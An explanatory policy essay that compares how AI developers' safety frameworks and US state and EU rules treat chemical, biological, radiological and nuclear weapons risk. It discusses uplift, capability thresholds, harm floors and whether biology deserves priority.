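# Whether chemical, radiological and nuclear risks from AI warrant the same precaution as biological risk

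## The four kinds of weapon and what precaution means for an AI model

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons kill or injure people by poison, disease, radiation or nuclear explosion. Companies that build the most advanced AI models usually treat the four as one area of danger. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, put CBRN first among the domains where it saw a consensus emerging. The worry is that a capable model could enable people to make such a weapon when they could never have done so alone. Early tests of whether models could do this looked mostly at biology. Whether the other three kinds deserve equal caution depends partly on facts about the weapons and partly on what caution means.

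### How each weapon harms people

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the treaty banning chemical weapons, defines them broadly in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* as chemicals used to cause death or harm through their toxic properties, together with the munitions that deliver them. Under this definition, a chemical with an ordinary industrial use becomes a weapon once someone intends to hurt people with it. Choking agents such as chlorine make the lungs fill with fluid. Blister agents such as mustard burn the skin, eyes and airways, and they injure far more people than they kill. Blood agents keep cells from using oxygen, and nerve agents such as sarin cause uncontrolled activity in muscles and glands. A chemical weapon harms only the people its chemical reaches, and wind or rain can dilute the chemical.

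Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins. In *Biological weapons*, the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) warns that the resulting diseases could be highly contagious and cross borders quickly. Contagiousness varies by disease. Smallpox passes from one person to another, unlike anthrax, so the first victims of a smallpox attack might be a small share of the total. Symptoms also appear days after exposure, and investigators may struggle to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one.

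Toxins fall between these two kinds. They are poisons that living things make, such as ricin from castor beans, and both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties prohibit them as weapons. They behave like chemicals in that they do not infect anyone and cannot copy themselves, as Vignati and Romero Cantú note in a presentation for diplomats at the OPCW. A company that applies strict safeguards to biology and loose ones to chemistry therefore has to decide which should cover ricin, because the category name does not determine the answer.

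Radiological weapons expose people to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known type is the "dirty bomb", which scatters the material with an ordinary explosive, though the Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* notes that an attacker could disperse it in other ways. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* (2022), most such devices would release too little radiation to kill anyone or make them severely ill, and the explosive itself would do more harm. The NRC expects fear, contaminated property and an expensive clean-up, and it calls the dirty bomb a weapon of "mass disruption".

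A nuclear weapon gets its force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The CDC's public guide *Nuclear Weapon* says the explosion produces a blast wave, intense light, heat and radiation, followed by radioactive dust that the wind can carry for miles. *Frequently asked questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that one detonation can destroy a city, along with the hospitals that would have treated the survivors. According to the NRC, a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb. Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and the other three kinds of weapon have no closely comparable requirement.

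### Where the category came from

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were grouped together before the acronym CBRN existed. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Three years later a United Nations body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, specified which weapons that phrase covered. UNODA's *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) gives the list: atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect.

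The commission dealt with conventional arms and used the definition to mark what lay outside its mandate, as the security scholar Christian Enemark recounts in *Farewell to WMD* (2011). TIME's *ARMAMENTS* records that a US adviser, Franklin Lindsay, proposed defining the weapons by scale instead, as anything able to destroy life and property like "a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". A dirty bomb would have been hard to fit under Lindsay's wording, but the list by type included it from the start.

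Later usage often narrowed the set to nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons, and "CBRN" added radiological weapons back. The labels never became stable. In *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, Carus (2012) counted more than 40 definitions of the term with some official standing and found that even the US Defense Department had adopted contradictory ones.

Some arms-control specialists objected to the category as well as the wording. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998) that grouping the weapons together made each harder to control. He wrote that chemical munitions are many orders of magnitude less lethal than nuclear ones of the same weight, and he wanted chemical weapons removed from the category. Masks, protective clothing and sometimes vaccines give real protection against chemical and biological attack,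 but he saw no meaningful technical defence against a nuclear warhead.

Enemark reached a similar conclusion for somewhat different reasons. He argued that chemical weapons belong with conventional ones because a single night of firebombing killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in 1945, more than any chemical attack he could cite. Biological weapons might kill on a huge scale, but he considered that the least likely outcome of an attack. He was scathing about a 1993 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which officials and academics often cited for the claim that anthrax could kill more people than a hydrogen bomb. The report described its figures as rough estimates resting on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions", but the people who cited it usually left that out. Cirincione (2005), in *The End of "WMD"*, announced that the reference work *Deadly Arsenals* would drop the term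 because it confused officials and justified bad policy.

The category also has defenders. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* calls the effort to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons among the most successful in the history of arms control. It also notes that the Outer Space and Seabed treaties restrict "weapons of mass destruction" without defining them, so a ban can be useful even when the category is loosely defined.

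The critics give good grounds for judging the four weapons separately, but their ranking doesn't carry over directly to AI. Panofsky and Enemark were thinking largely about states and armies, for which nuclear weapons come first by a wide margin. AI companies worry mainly about individuals and small groups. Panofsky saw that the order changes for such groups and individuals. He thought nuclear terrorism unlikely without a state sponsor, and called chemical and particularly biological weapons "a clear danger" in terrorist hands.

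### Uplift, thresholds and safeguards

Someone who has passed one college biology course and wants to start an outbreak might find hundreds of papers with a search engine, fail to tell which ones matter, make a mistake and give up. With an AI model, the same person could describe the mistake and ask what to do next. Researchers call any extra chance of success that comes from the model *uplift*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how much the model increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, beyond what public tools alone would allow.

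Whether a model gives uplift under that definition depends heavily on what it is compared with. A dangerous-looking answer gives no uplift if the first page of search results has the same content. If developers count other companies' models among the "public tools", each new release may add only a little uplift over the one before, even as the total grows. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Some developers avoid it by fixing the baseline at a past date. OpenAI, for example, compares its models with the tools available in 2021.

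A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protection. For the would-be attacker above, the threshold might be that the model significantly helps a person with basic technical training who is trying to make a known biological weapon. The developer tests the model and then decides whether to treat it as having reached that level. This decision is called a *designation*, and the developer can make it without proof. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold but applied the designation as a precaution. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, calling the step provisional.

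The developer then applies *safeguards*. It can train the model to refuse, add a classifier (a second model that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones), and vet users before giving them fuller access. It can also protect the model's weights, the files that hold everything the model has learned, since a thief who copied them could remove the other protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, lists classifier guards, access controls and security controls among the measures that Anthropic attaches to its chemical and biological thresholds. In the example, the novice who asks about the failed step gets a refusal, while a vetted vaccine researcher with a similar question might get an answer.

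### Two meanings of "the same precaution"

The same precaution for all four kinds of weapon could mean equal evidence or equal protection. Under equal evidence, a developer needs as much proof of danger to designate a model a chemical weapons risk as to designate it a biological weapons risk. Under equal protection, the safeguards are equally strong once the designation is made. Anthropic separated the two in an earlier version of its policy, in which the threshold determined when to upgrade protections and the required safeguards determined what standard then applied.

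A policy can require the same evidence of risk in every domain but vary the protection that follows, or vary the evidence and keep the protection the same. For example, one developer might require the same kind of controlled trial in every domain. After a positive result in biology, it adds classifiers, user vetting and tight security for the weights, but after a positive result for radiological weapons, it only trains the model to refuse. Another developer might designate a model as a biological risk as soon as it cannot rule out uplift, wait for positive proof in chemistry, and apply identical safeguards in both cases.

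Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, show where equal evidence can lead. They set one rule for all four domains: the scenario had to aim at 100 or more casualties, and the model had to improve attack plans by a meaningful and statistically significant margin over a search engine. In their test of a model before release, the only domain with confirmed uplift was the radiological one. A developer that followed this result mechanically, with equal safeguards for every designation, would put its heaviest protection around the weapon that the NRC expects to kill few people or none. (Even here "the same rule" was not quite the same test. The chemical and biological scenarios included making the weapon; the nuclear one dealt with acquiring and moving material, and had no production step.)

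A little arithmetic shows why someone might want *unequal* evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives real uplift, *L* the expected harm from releasing it unprotected if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate work they block. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*.

If *L* is a hundred times larger for one weapon than for another and *C* is the same, the developer should act on a probability a hundred times smaller. By this reasoning, using a single standard of proof for all four weapons means being less careful about the worst of them. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on estimates of *L*, which are poor.

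### What the comparison turns on

That estimate depends on how severe an attack would be, how easily an attacker can get what the weapon requires, how much the AI model contributes, and what other defences stand in the way.

Whether an attack counts as catastrophic depends on the threshold used. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A chemical attack could exceed the state laws' casualty threshold but fall well short of the UK's. A dirty bomb seems more likely to meet a threshold through clean-up costs than through deaths.

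The weapons also differ in what limits access to them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with participants who had never worked in a biology lab, opens by noting that skill is one of the main barriers to biological work because the equipment is common and the materials are naturally abundant, whereas governments can control nuclear threats by controlling fissile material. Skill also seems to be the barrier that a language model is best placed to lower, since it can explain a procedure but cannot supply fissile material.

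Other defences work at different stages of an attack. Guards and licences keep radioactive sources away from thieves, companies that sell DNA can screen their orders, and medical treatment reduces deaths after a successful attack.

Anterola and colleagues combine these factors in one formula. The expected harm from a type of attack is the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm when it does. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of getting through each stage, from planning to release, because failure at any stage ends the attempt.

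An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of getting the planning right from 1 in 5 to 4 in 5, a fourfold uplift, for each of two weapons. For weapon A, the chance of getting through all the remaining stages is 1 in 100, and a successful attack kills 20 people. For weapon B, that chance is 1 in 100,000, and a successful attack kills 100,000. With ten attempts a year on each weapon, the model adds 1.2 expected deaths a year through weapon A and 6 through weapon B, so weapon B is the larger concern even though an attack with it is far less likely to succeed. If the chance of getting through weapon B's remaining stages were ten times lower, its figure would drop to 0.6, half that of weapon A, with no change in the AI model. Real inputs are scarce. When Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to biological weapons, they gave no values for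 the number of attempts or the harm per attack, and judged the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

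## How developers' policies and laws now treat the four

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a single CBRN category and later removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds that trigger their strongest safeguards. Google's first framework, in May 2024, covered only biosecurity, but its current one has a threshold for all four weapons together. Laws in California and New York and a European Union code also name all four. Many of these documents also set a harm floor, the smallest number of casualties or amount of damage that counts as catastrophic, and a listed weapon can still have little chance of reaching it.

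### How nuclear and radiological weapons left the main thresholds

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked CBRN risks as one category. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept biology and chemistry together as a "tracked category", which means that OpenAI tests each major new model for these risks and prepares safeguards before a model crosses a threshold. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests but has set no threshold.

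To qualify for tracking, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the AI model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
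- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI gives three reasons for the move: building a working weapon requires expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment are difficult to get, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It doesn't say which criterion nuclear weapons fail. The first two reasons make an AI-assisted weapon less plausible, and the third makes the risk hard to measure. None of them suggests that a nuclear attack would do too little harm to count, so reading the tracked categories as a ranking of dangers would understate the danger of nuclear weapons.

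OpenAI's case for moving radiological weapons is weaker. Scattering radioactive material doesn't require fissile material, so the main physical barrier OpenAI cites doesn't apply. OpenAI calls the two risks related but distinct, and prioritizes nuclear research because a nuclear attack would probably be much worse. It comes close to arguing, but never quite says, that a dirty bomb is unlikely to reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties. That argument would fit the NRC's expectation that a dirty bomb would cause few deaths.

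OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear and radiological weapons, and it tests those refusals. OpenAI says it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or greatly speed up the creation of a nuclear one undetected. It has not set a threshold in advance for either type of weapon.

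Anthropic made a similar change ten months later. Its October 2024 policy had one CBRN threshold. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* lists it as one of only two thresholds that would require stronger safeguards. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, according to Anthropic's (2026) online version history. This made the nuclear part of the label more meaningful, since a state is more likely than a lone attacker to have fissile material.

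Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rewrote the whole policy. Its two weapons thresholds name chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear or radiological ones. The first covers known weapons and people with basic technical training, and the second covers novel weapons and better-resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, gives the criteria behind the new list. Anthropic looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and where AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless AI seems likely to change that pattern. It gives extra weight to threats that come with little early warning. Anthropic also argues that it will build better safeguards by studying a few risks closely than by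 spreading its effort over many.

A nuclear weapon scores very high on damage, but a model's contribution is hard to separate from the material and money a programme already has. A radiological weapon is easier to attempt but scores low on damage. These reasons for dropping nuclear and radiological weapons are inferred, because Anthropic works through its criteria only for the threats it kept.

Anthropic's usage policy still prohibits CBRN misuse in general, so a request for help with a nuclear weapon would violate it. However, a model's ability to give such help has no separate designation. The current scaling policy does have a threshold for AI that automates research, and it cites weapons development as an example of a field where sudden progress could threaten international security, but for now Anthropic evaluates that threshold only on AI research.

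### Chemical weapons under a biological standard

Both companies still group chemical risk with biological risk, though neither treats the two equally. OpenAI commits in a footnote to building safeguards against both, but says it will prioritise biological tests because biological attacks could be more severe. It uses the results of those tests as indicators for the whole category.

Under this arrangement, a model that does well enough in biology gets chemical safeguards even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous in chemistry, which errs on the side of caution. The arrangement works less well for a model that is unusually skilled in chemistry but mediocre in biology, because it might stay below the threshold. General-purpose models probably improve in both sciences together, which would make such a model rare, but a specialised model might not follow this pattern.

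OpenAI's policy focuses more on biology at its higher risk threshold than at its lower one. A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if it can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the higher one, "Critical", if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's example is a new pathogen comparable to those in the CDC's most dangerous class. A model also reaches "Critical" if, when connected to equipment, it could carry out the whole production of a biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI associates this level with millions of deaths. A chemical weapon could in principle meet the first criterion for "Critical", but the second covers only biological threats.

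Anthropic gives fuller reasons for putting biology first. It points out that pathogens have caused some of the worst catastrophes in history. It also thinks that gaps in knowledge and skill hold biological attackers back, and that a model can help fill them. A chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and participants in a Frontier Model Forum workshop. It says biology is its priority for now and that it will keep examining chemical threats.

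The argument about repeated attacks is good if "catastrophic" means a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. It is much weaker if the word means 50 casualties, since one attack could then be enough and there would be no series to interrupt. The trillions of dollars in losses that Anthropic cites as evidence of biological damage come from the COVID-19 pandemic. They are good evidence of what a pandemic costs, but provide little evidence about whether an attacker could start one. Anthropic itself says that terrorist attacks with either chemical or biological weapons have been rare and caused limited casualties, so its ranking depends on the harm biological weapons *could* cause.

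Anthropic, too, focuses more on biology in practice than its labels suggest. All the tests in its February summary of chemical and biological capabilities concern biology, as do all eight test questions in its reward programme for outsiders who break through the classifiers. Anthropic also plans its defences around an attacker who needs guidance for weeks or months, because it expects the biological work to be slow.

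The novel-weapons threshold is even harder for chemical weapons to meet. In version 3.0, it applied to weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Chemical agents can't spread from person to person, so it would take an extraordinarily large release to come close.

Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, in version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and left it unchanged in version 3.4 in July. The threshold now depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from top programmes. A model meets the threshold if it would let this team design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise need. A footnote sets the harm at events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.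 The revised threshold thus requires somewhat less harm than before but a larger contribution from the AI.

The second change mattered within months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company judged that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Half of the old threshold's definition was that a model could "significantly help" such attackers, and it would have been hard to argue that the August finding did not meet that half.

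In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts the replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, a policy's exact wording is a weaker guide to what a company will do than it appears. His heading "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production" fairly reflects how chemical risk is formally covered but treated as secondary to biological risk.

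Anthropic also drops chemical weapons in its advice to governments. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), proposes legal duties for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic chose these because it considers them severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of AI soon, and it expects the list to change. The framework also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which a chemical attack could meet. But the proposed testing duties apply only to the listed risks, so a developer would have to test for biological weapons but not for chemical ones.

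### Google's two levels and the other developers

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, treats CBRN as one domain and divides it by severity of harm. A model reaches the "critical capability level" when the help it gives people with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked capability level" for a material risk of attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

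At both the tracked and critical levels, Google develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk before releasing the model to the public. At the critical level, it must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google recommends a specific security standard for the model's weights at that level, designed with insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers in mind. For the tracked level, it recommends no specific standard and says it will apply the process proportionately.

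This resembles Franklin Lindsay's rejected 1948 proposal to define the weapons by how much they destroy. A limited chemical attack could fall under the lower level and a pandemic under the higher one, without anyone having to decide whether all chemical risks warrant the same treatment as biological ones. It also wouldn't matter whether ricin counts as a chemical or a biological weapon. Google also considers how often related attacks have happened and how severe they were, so its safeguards can differ between weapons at the same level.

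The scheme has two weaknesses. First, Google doesn't define "severe" or "significant" by a number of deaths or dollars, or list the reference scenarios in which it looks for uplift, so outsiders can't predict how it would classify a particular attack. Second, the CBRN level covers actors with low to medium resources, which probably excludes a state with access to fissile material, the most plausible user of nuclear uplift.

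Other developers are similarly divided on whether to group all four risks. Microsoft and Amazon each published a framework in February 2025 with a single CBRN category, and xAI's framework of August 2025 also names CBRN weapons together. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed the five criteria above.

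### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident in which the model has done one of several listed things. One of these is providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's RAISE Act names the same four kinds of weapon.

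The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists CBRN among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. It covers models that make attacks or accidents much easier or more damaging, and sets no minimum number of casualties.

These rules led OpenAI to include all four weapons in its policy documents again. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European requirements, defines CBRN as one category of risk. But OpenAI writes that it builds safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats and prioritizes biological tests. Of the three risk tiers, the middle one covers help to novices with known biological or chemical threats, and the top one closely follows the old "Critical" threshold. No tier describes a nuclear or radiological capability. For those weapons, OpenAI repeats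 its 2025 reasoning and promises further research.

OpenAI also keeps the *Preparedness Framework* in force and explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. In its scaling policy, it uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and it addresses SB 53's definition in a separate compliance document.

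| Document | Date | Weapons named | Harm floor | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | All four, in two groups | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Thresholds for biology and chemistry, using biological tests; research only for the other two |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | All four | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | One definition; developers design their own frameworks |
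| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | All four | Same as California | Same definition of the weapons risk |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | All four | No number | One category that developers must assess |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | April 2026 | All four | "Severe" and "significant", without numbers | Two levels, divided by scale of harm |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | All four | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | One category; tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
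| Anthropic, proposal to governments | June 2026 | Biological | In line with California | Testing duties for biological weapons only |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | July 2026 | Chemical and biological | No number for known weapons; comparable to COVID-19 or worse for novel ones | Two thresholds; biology has priority in practice |

### What a lower floor brings in

A chemical attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 200 would cause 230 casualties, more than four times California's threshold. The same attack would fall far short of OpenAI's 2025 definition, which requires "thousands" of casualties.

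Injuries matter a great deal here, especially with blister agents. In its legal framework, OpenAI paraphrases the law's minimum as more than 50 *fatalities*, which would exclude the attack with 30 deaths. The wording may make no practical difference, because OpenAI presents the figure as one example of what its definition includes. But a company that used it to choose test scenarios would miss some chemical attacks that the law covers.

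The financial threshold drops even more steeply than the casualty threshold, from hundreds of billions of dollars to one billion. Cleaning up after a dirty bomb could cost more than $1 billion, though it would take a far larger disaster to cause hundreds of billions in damage. California's requirement of expert-level assistance might still exclude attacks that need only stolen material and ordinary information.

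A floor of thousands has the opposite effect. Contagious disease and nuclear explosions pass it most easily, but OpenAI then sets nuclear weapons aside, largely because it can't test for them properly. That leaves biology, with chemistry grouped with it. The priority OpenAI and Anthropic give to biology therefore reflects their choice of floor as well as facts about the weapons.

The low floor has its own drawback, because it puts attacks of very different severity in the same category. An attack that kills 60 people and a pandemic that kills a million both count as catastrophic in California, and SB 53 leaves developers to decide which deserves more effort. OpenAI and Anthropic decide this in their own policies, which set higher floors, and keep separate documents for the legal floor. Google's tracked level brings smaller attacks into its main framework, but Google gives no number, so nobody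 outside the company can tell whether "significant" harm begins at 50 casualties or well above.

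## The main answers to the question

Developers, officials and researchers give four main answers. Some apply one standard to all four types of weapon, while others put biological risk first. A smaller group thinks chemical weapons, and perhaps radiological ones, get less attention than they deserve. Several developers treat nuclear weapons as mainly a matter for governments. These positions can be combined, as when OpenAI and Anthropic put biological risk first and rely on the US government for much of their nuclear work.

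### One standard for all four

In the spring of 2025, a single standard for all CBRN weapons was still common. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the thresholds of six member companies, and three of them (Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft) applied theirs to CBRN weapons as a whole. Amazon asked whether a model would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". Microsoft's three levels rose as the attacker needed less skill or the weapon became more novel. Neither company varied its wording by kind of weapon.

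These companies seem to have adopted a single standard without much public argument, so the best case for it has to draw on arguments from legislators and from people who hold other views.

One answer starts from the point that a threshold based on scale of harm already accounts for differences between weapons. Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards whenever a model could help someone cause a mass-casualty event. Help with a nerve agent would meet the threshold if the resulting attack could plausibly kill enough people, but help with a dirty bomb that would kill nobody would not. The developer doesn't need to rank weapons separately, because its estimates of harm already determine the ranking.

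In June 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commented on draft guidance for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Center suggested that "CBRN capabilities" should mean AI capabilities that could enable society-wide harm by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means. But it also urged NIST to treat the four separately, because preventing each kind of harm requires such different actions. The same definition of danger can therefore cover all four risks even if their safeguards differ.

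A harm-based threshold covers chemical weapons only if it is low, so supporters of a single standard must also argue that an attack with dozens of deaths is bad enough to count. The Californian and New York laws treat it as bad enough. Supporters can add that elected legislators have made this judgement and that a private company should not set a threshold many times higher. Opponents can reply that the laws still let the developer decide how much effort each risk deserves.

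The third premise is about dangers that developers can't rule out. Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would give real help to people with a basic technical education. It at first concentrated both its tests and the safeguards on biology. But if failing to rule out danger is enough reason to act, it should be enough in chemistry too, where developers publish fewer tests and can rule out less.

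In *Dark Speculation*, a general work on AI risk, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot put probabilities on disasters they have never thought of and tend to infer future risks only from past experience. On that view, the small number of past chemical and radiological terrorist attacks is weak evidence of safety once attackers can use AI.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint about OpenAI's 2025 framework. He distrusts any policy of defending only against dangers the company can describe in detail, and he wanted OpenAI to define thresholds for its research categories even where it could not yet measure them. He wrote that needing more research on a risk doesn't make the risk go away. He was thinking mainly of AI autonomy, but the research categories also include nuclear and radiological weapons.

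Arguing from ignorance has no clear limit. There are many risks that nobody has ruled out, and a developer that applied its strongest safeguards to all of them would block a lot of ordinary chemistry and physics. Ignorance about chemical uplift is also partly a choice, since a developer could run more tests. The argument is most convincing as a reason to test the neglected domains soon and to be careful until the results are in.

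### If attackers switch weapons

Another argument for one standard is that attackers may switch to whichever weapon has the weaker safeguards. A developer that blocks help with pathogens but answers questions about nerve agents might change an attacker's choice of weapon without preventing the attack.

A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. Let *B* be the expected deaths from one attempt with a biological weapon, *K* the expected deaths from one attempt with a chemical weapon, and *s* the share of blocked biological attackers who turn to chemicals instead. Each biological attempt that the safeguards block then prevents

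*B* − *s* × *K*

deaths on average. Take invented numbers in which a biological attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, so that *B* is 10, and a chemical attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 20, so that *K* is 2. If every blocked attacker gives up, the safeguard prevents 10 deaths per attempt. If they all switch, it still prevents 8. Switching makes chemical safeguards more valuable here, but it comes nowhere near making them as valuable as biological ones.

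If the biological attempt is instead ten times less likely to succeed, *B* is 1. If all the attackers then switch, the safeguard adds one expected death per attempt, because it moves them from a weapon that almost never works to one that sometimes does. The safeguard breaks even when half of the attackers switch (*s* = *B* / *K*). So a safeguard for biology alone could do harm, but only if biological attacks are very unlikely to succeed and attackers switch readily.

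Some groups have at least been open to more than one type of weapon. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recounts that al-Qaeda's leaders spoke of both chemical and nuclear weapons, and that in May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a fatwa approving the use of weapons of mass destruction against American civilians. Such statements are good evidence of interest, but little evidence of whether a group could drop one programme and start another. Bergen also calls the subject "a history of hype" in his subtitle.

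Attackers can probably switch to a different type of weapon most easily before they have started work. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, note that making and using a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps from making and using a virus. They mean this as an argument for separate safety tests, but it also implies that a group can't carry much of its biological work over to chemistry. Hardly anyone can switch to a nuclear weapon, because fissile material is so hard to get. The possibility of switching is therefore a reason to guard against chemical weapons, toxins and possibly radiological weapons along with pathogens, but it gives little reason to include nuclear weapons in a common standard.

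Attackers can also switch to guns and ordinary explosives, which are easier to get than chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer that guarded against those four equally would still leave attackers the most familiar weapons. Anyone worried about this kind of switching should probably want safeguards that cover explosives too, at least for requests that show an intent to kill.

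Hersman and Nelson warn that attackers may move from smaller weapons to larger ones. A person who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today, they write, "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". If that happens, a developer has a reason to monitor chemical requests as well as refuse them, even when the chemical attack itself would be small, because the requests could be an early sign of a biological attack. They present this as a possibility and cite no case.

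### Biology first

OpenAI ranks biological risk above chemical risk on severity alone. It set a high threshold for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

This view rests mainly on the premise that only a contagious agent enables a small group to kill millions, because an infection can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped doing anything. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that someone could try to make such an agent, "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible.

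The Johns Hopkins Center distinguished harm to individuals from harm to a whole society. It thought NIST's phrase "dangerous biological materials" was too broad, because it would cover both a laboratory reagent that can cause a severe allergic reaction and a pathogen that could start a pandemic. It argued that the draft wording would also cover general information about anthrax, which doesn't add much real risk. It wanted organisations to start with AI tools that make it much easier to produce pathogens that could start a pandemic, whether by creating new ones or by bringing back viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories.

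The Center was comparing biological risks with one another, and its comments state that its experts do not assess the threat from chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Using its distinction to rank biological risks above chemical ones therefore extends it. The extension seems reasonable, because a chemical release rarely threatens a whole society. But the same reasoning also divides biological threats, placing anthrax and ricin nearer to chemical weapons. "Pandemics first" would be a more accurate name for the position, and Anthropic comes close to using it when it says it prioritises "biological threats with pandemic potential".

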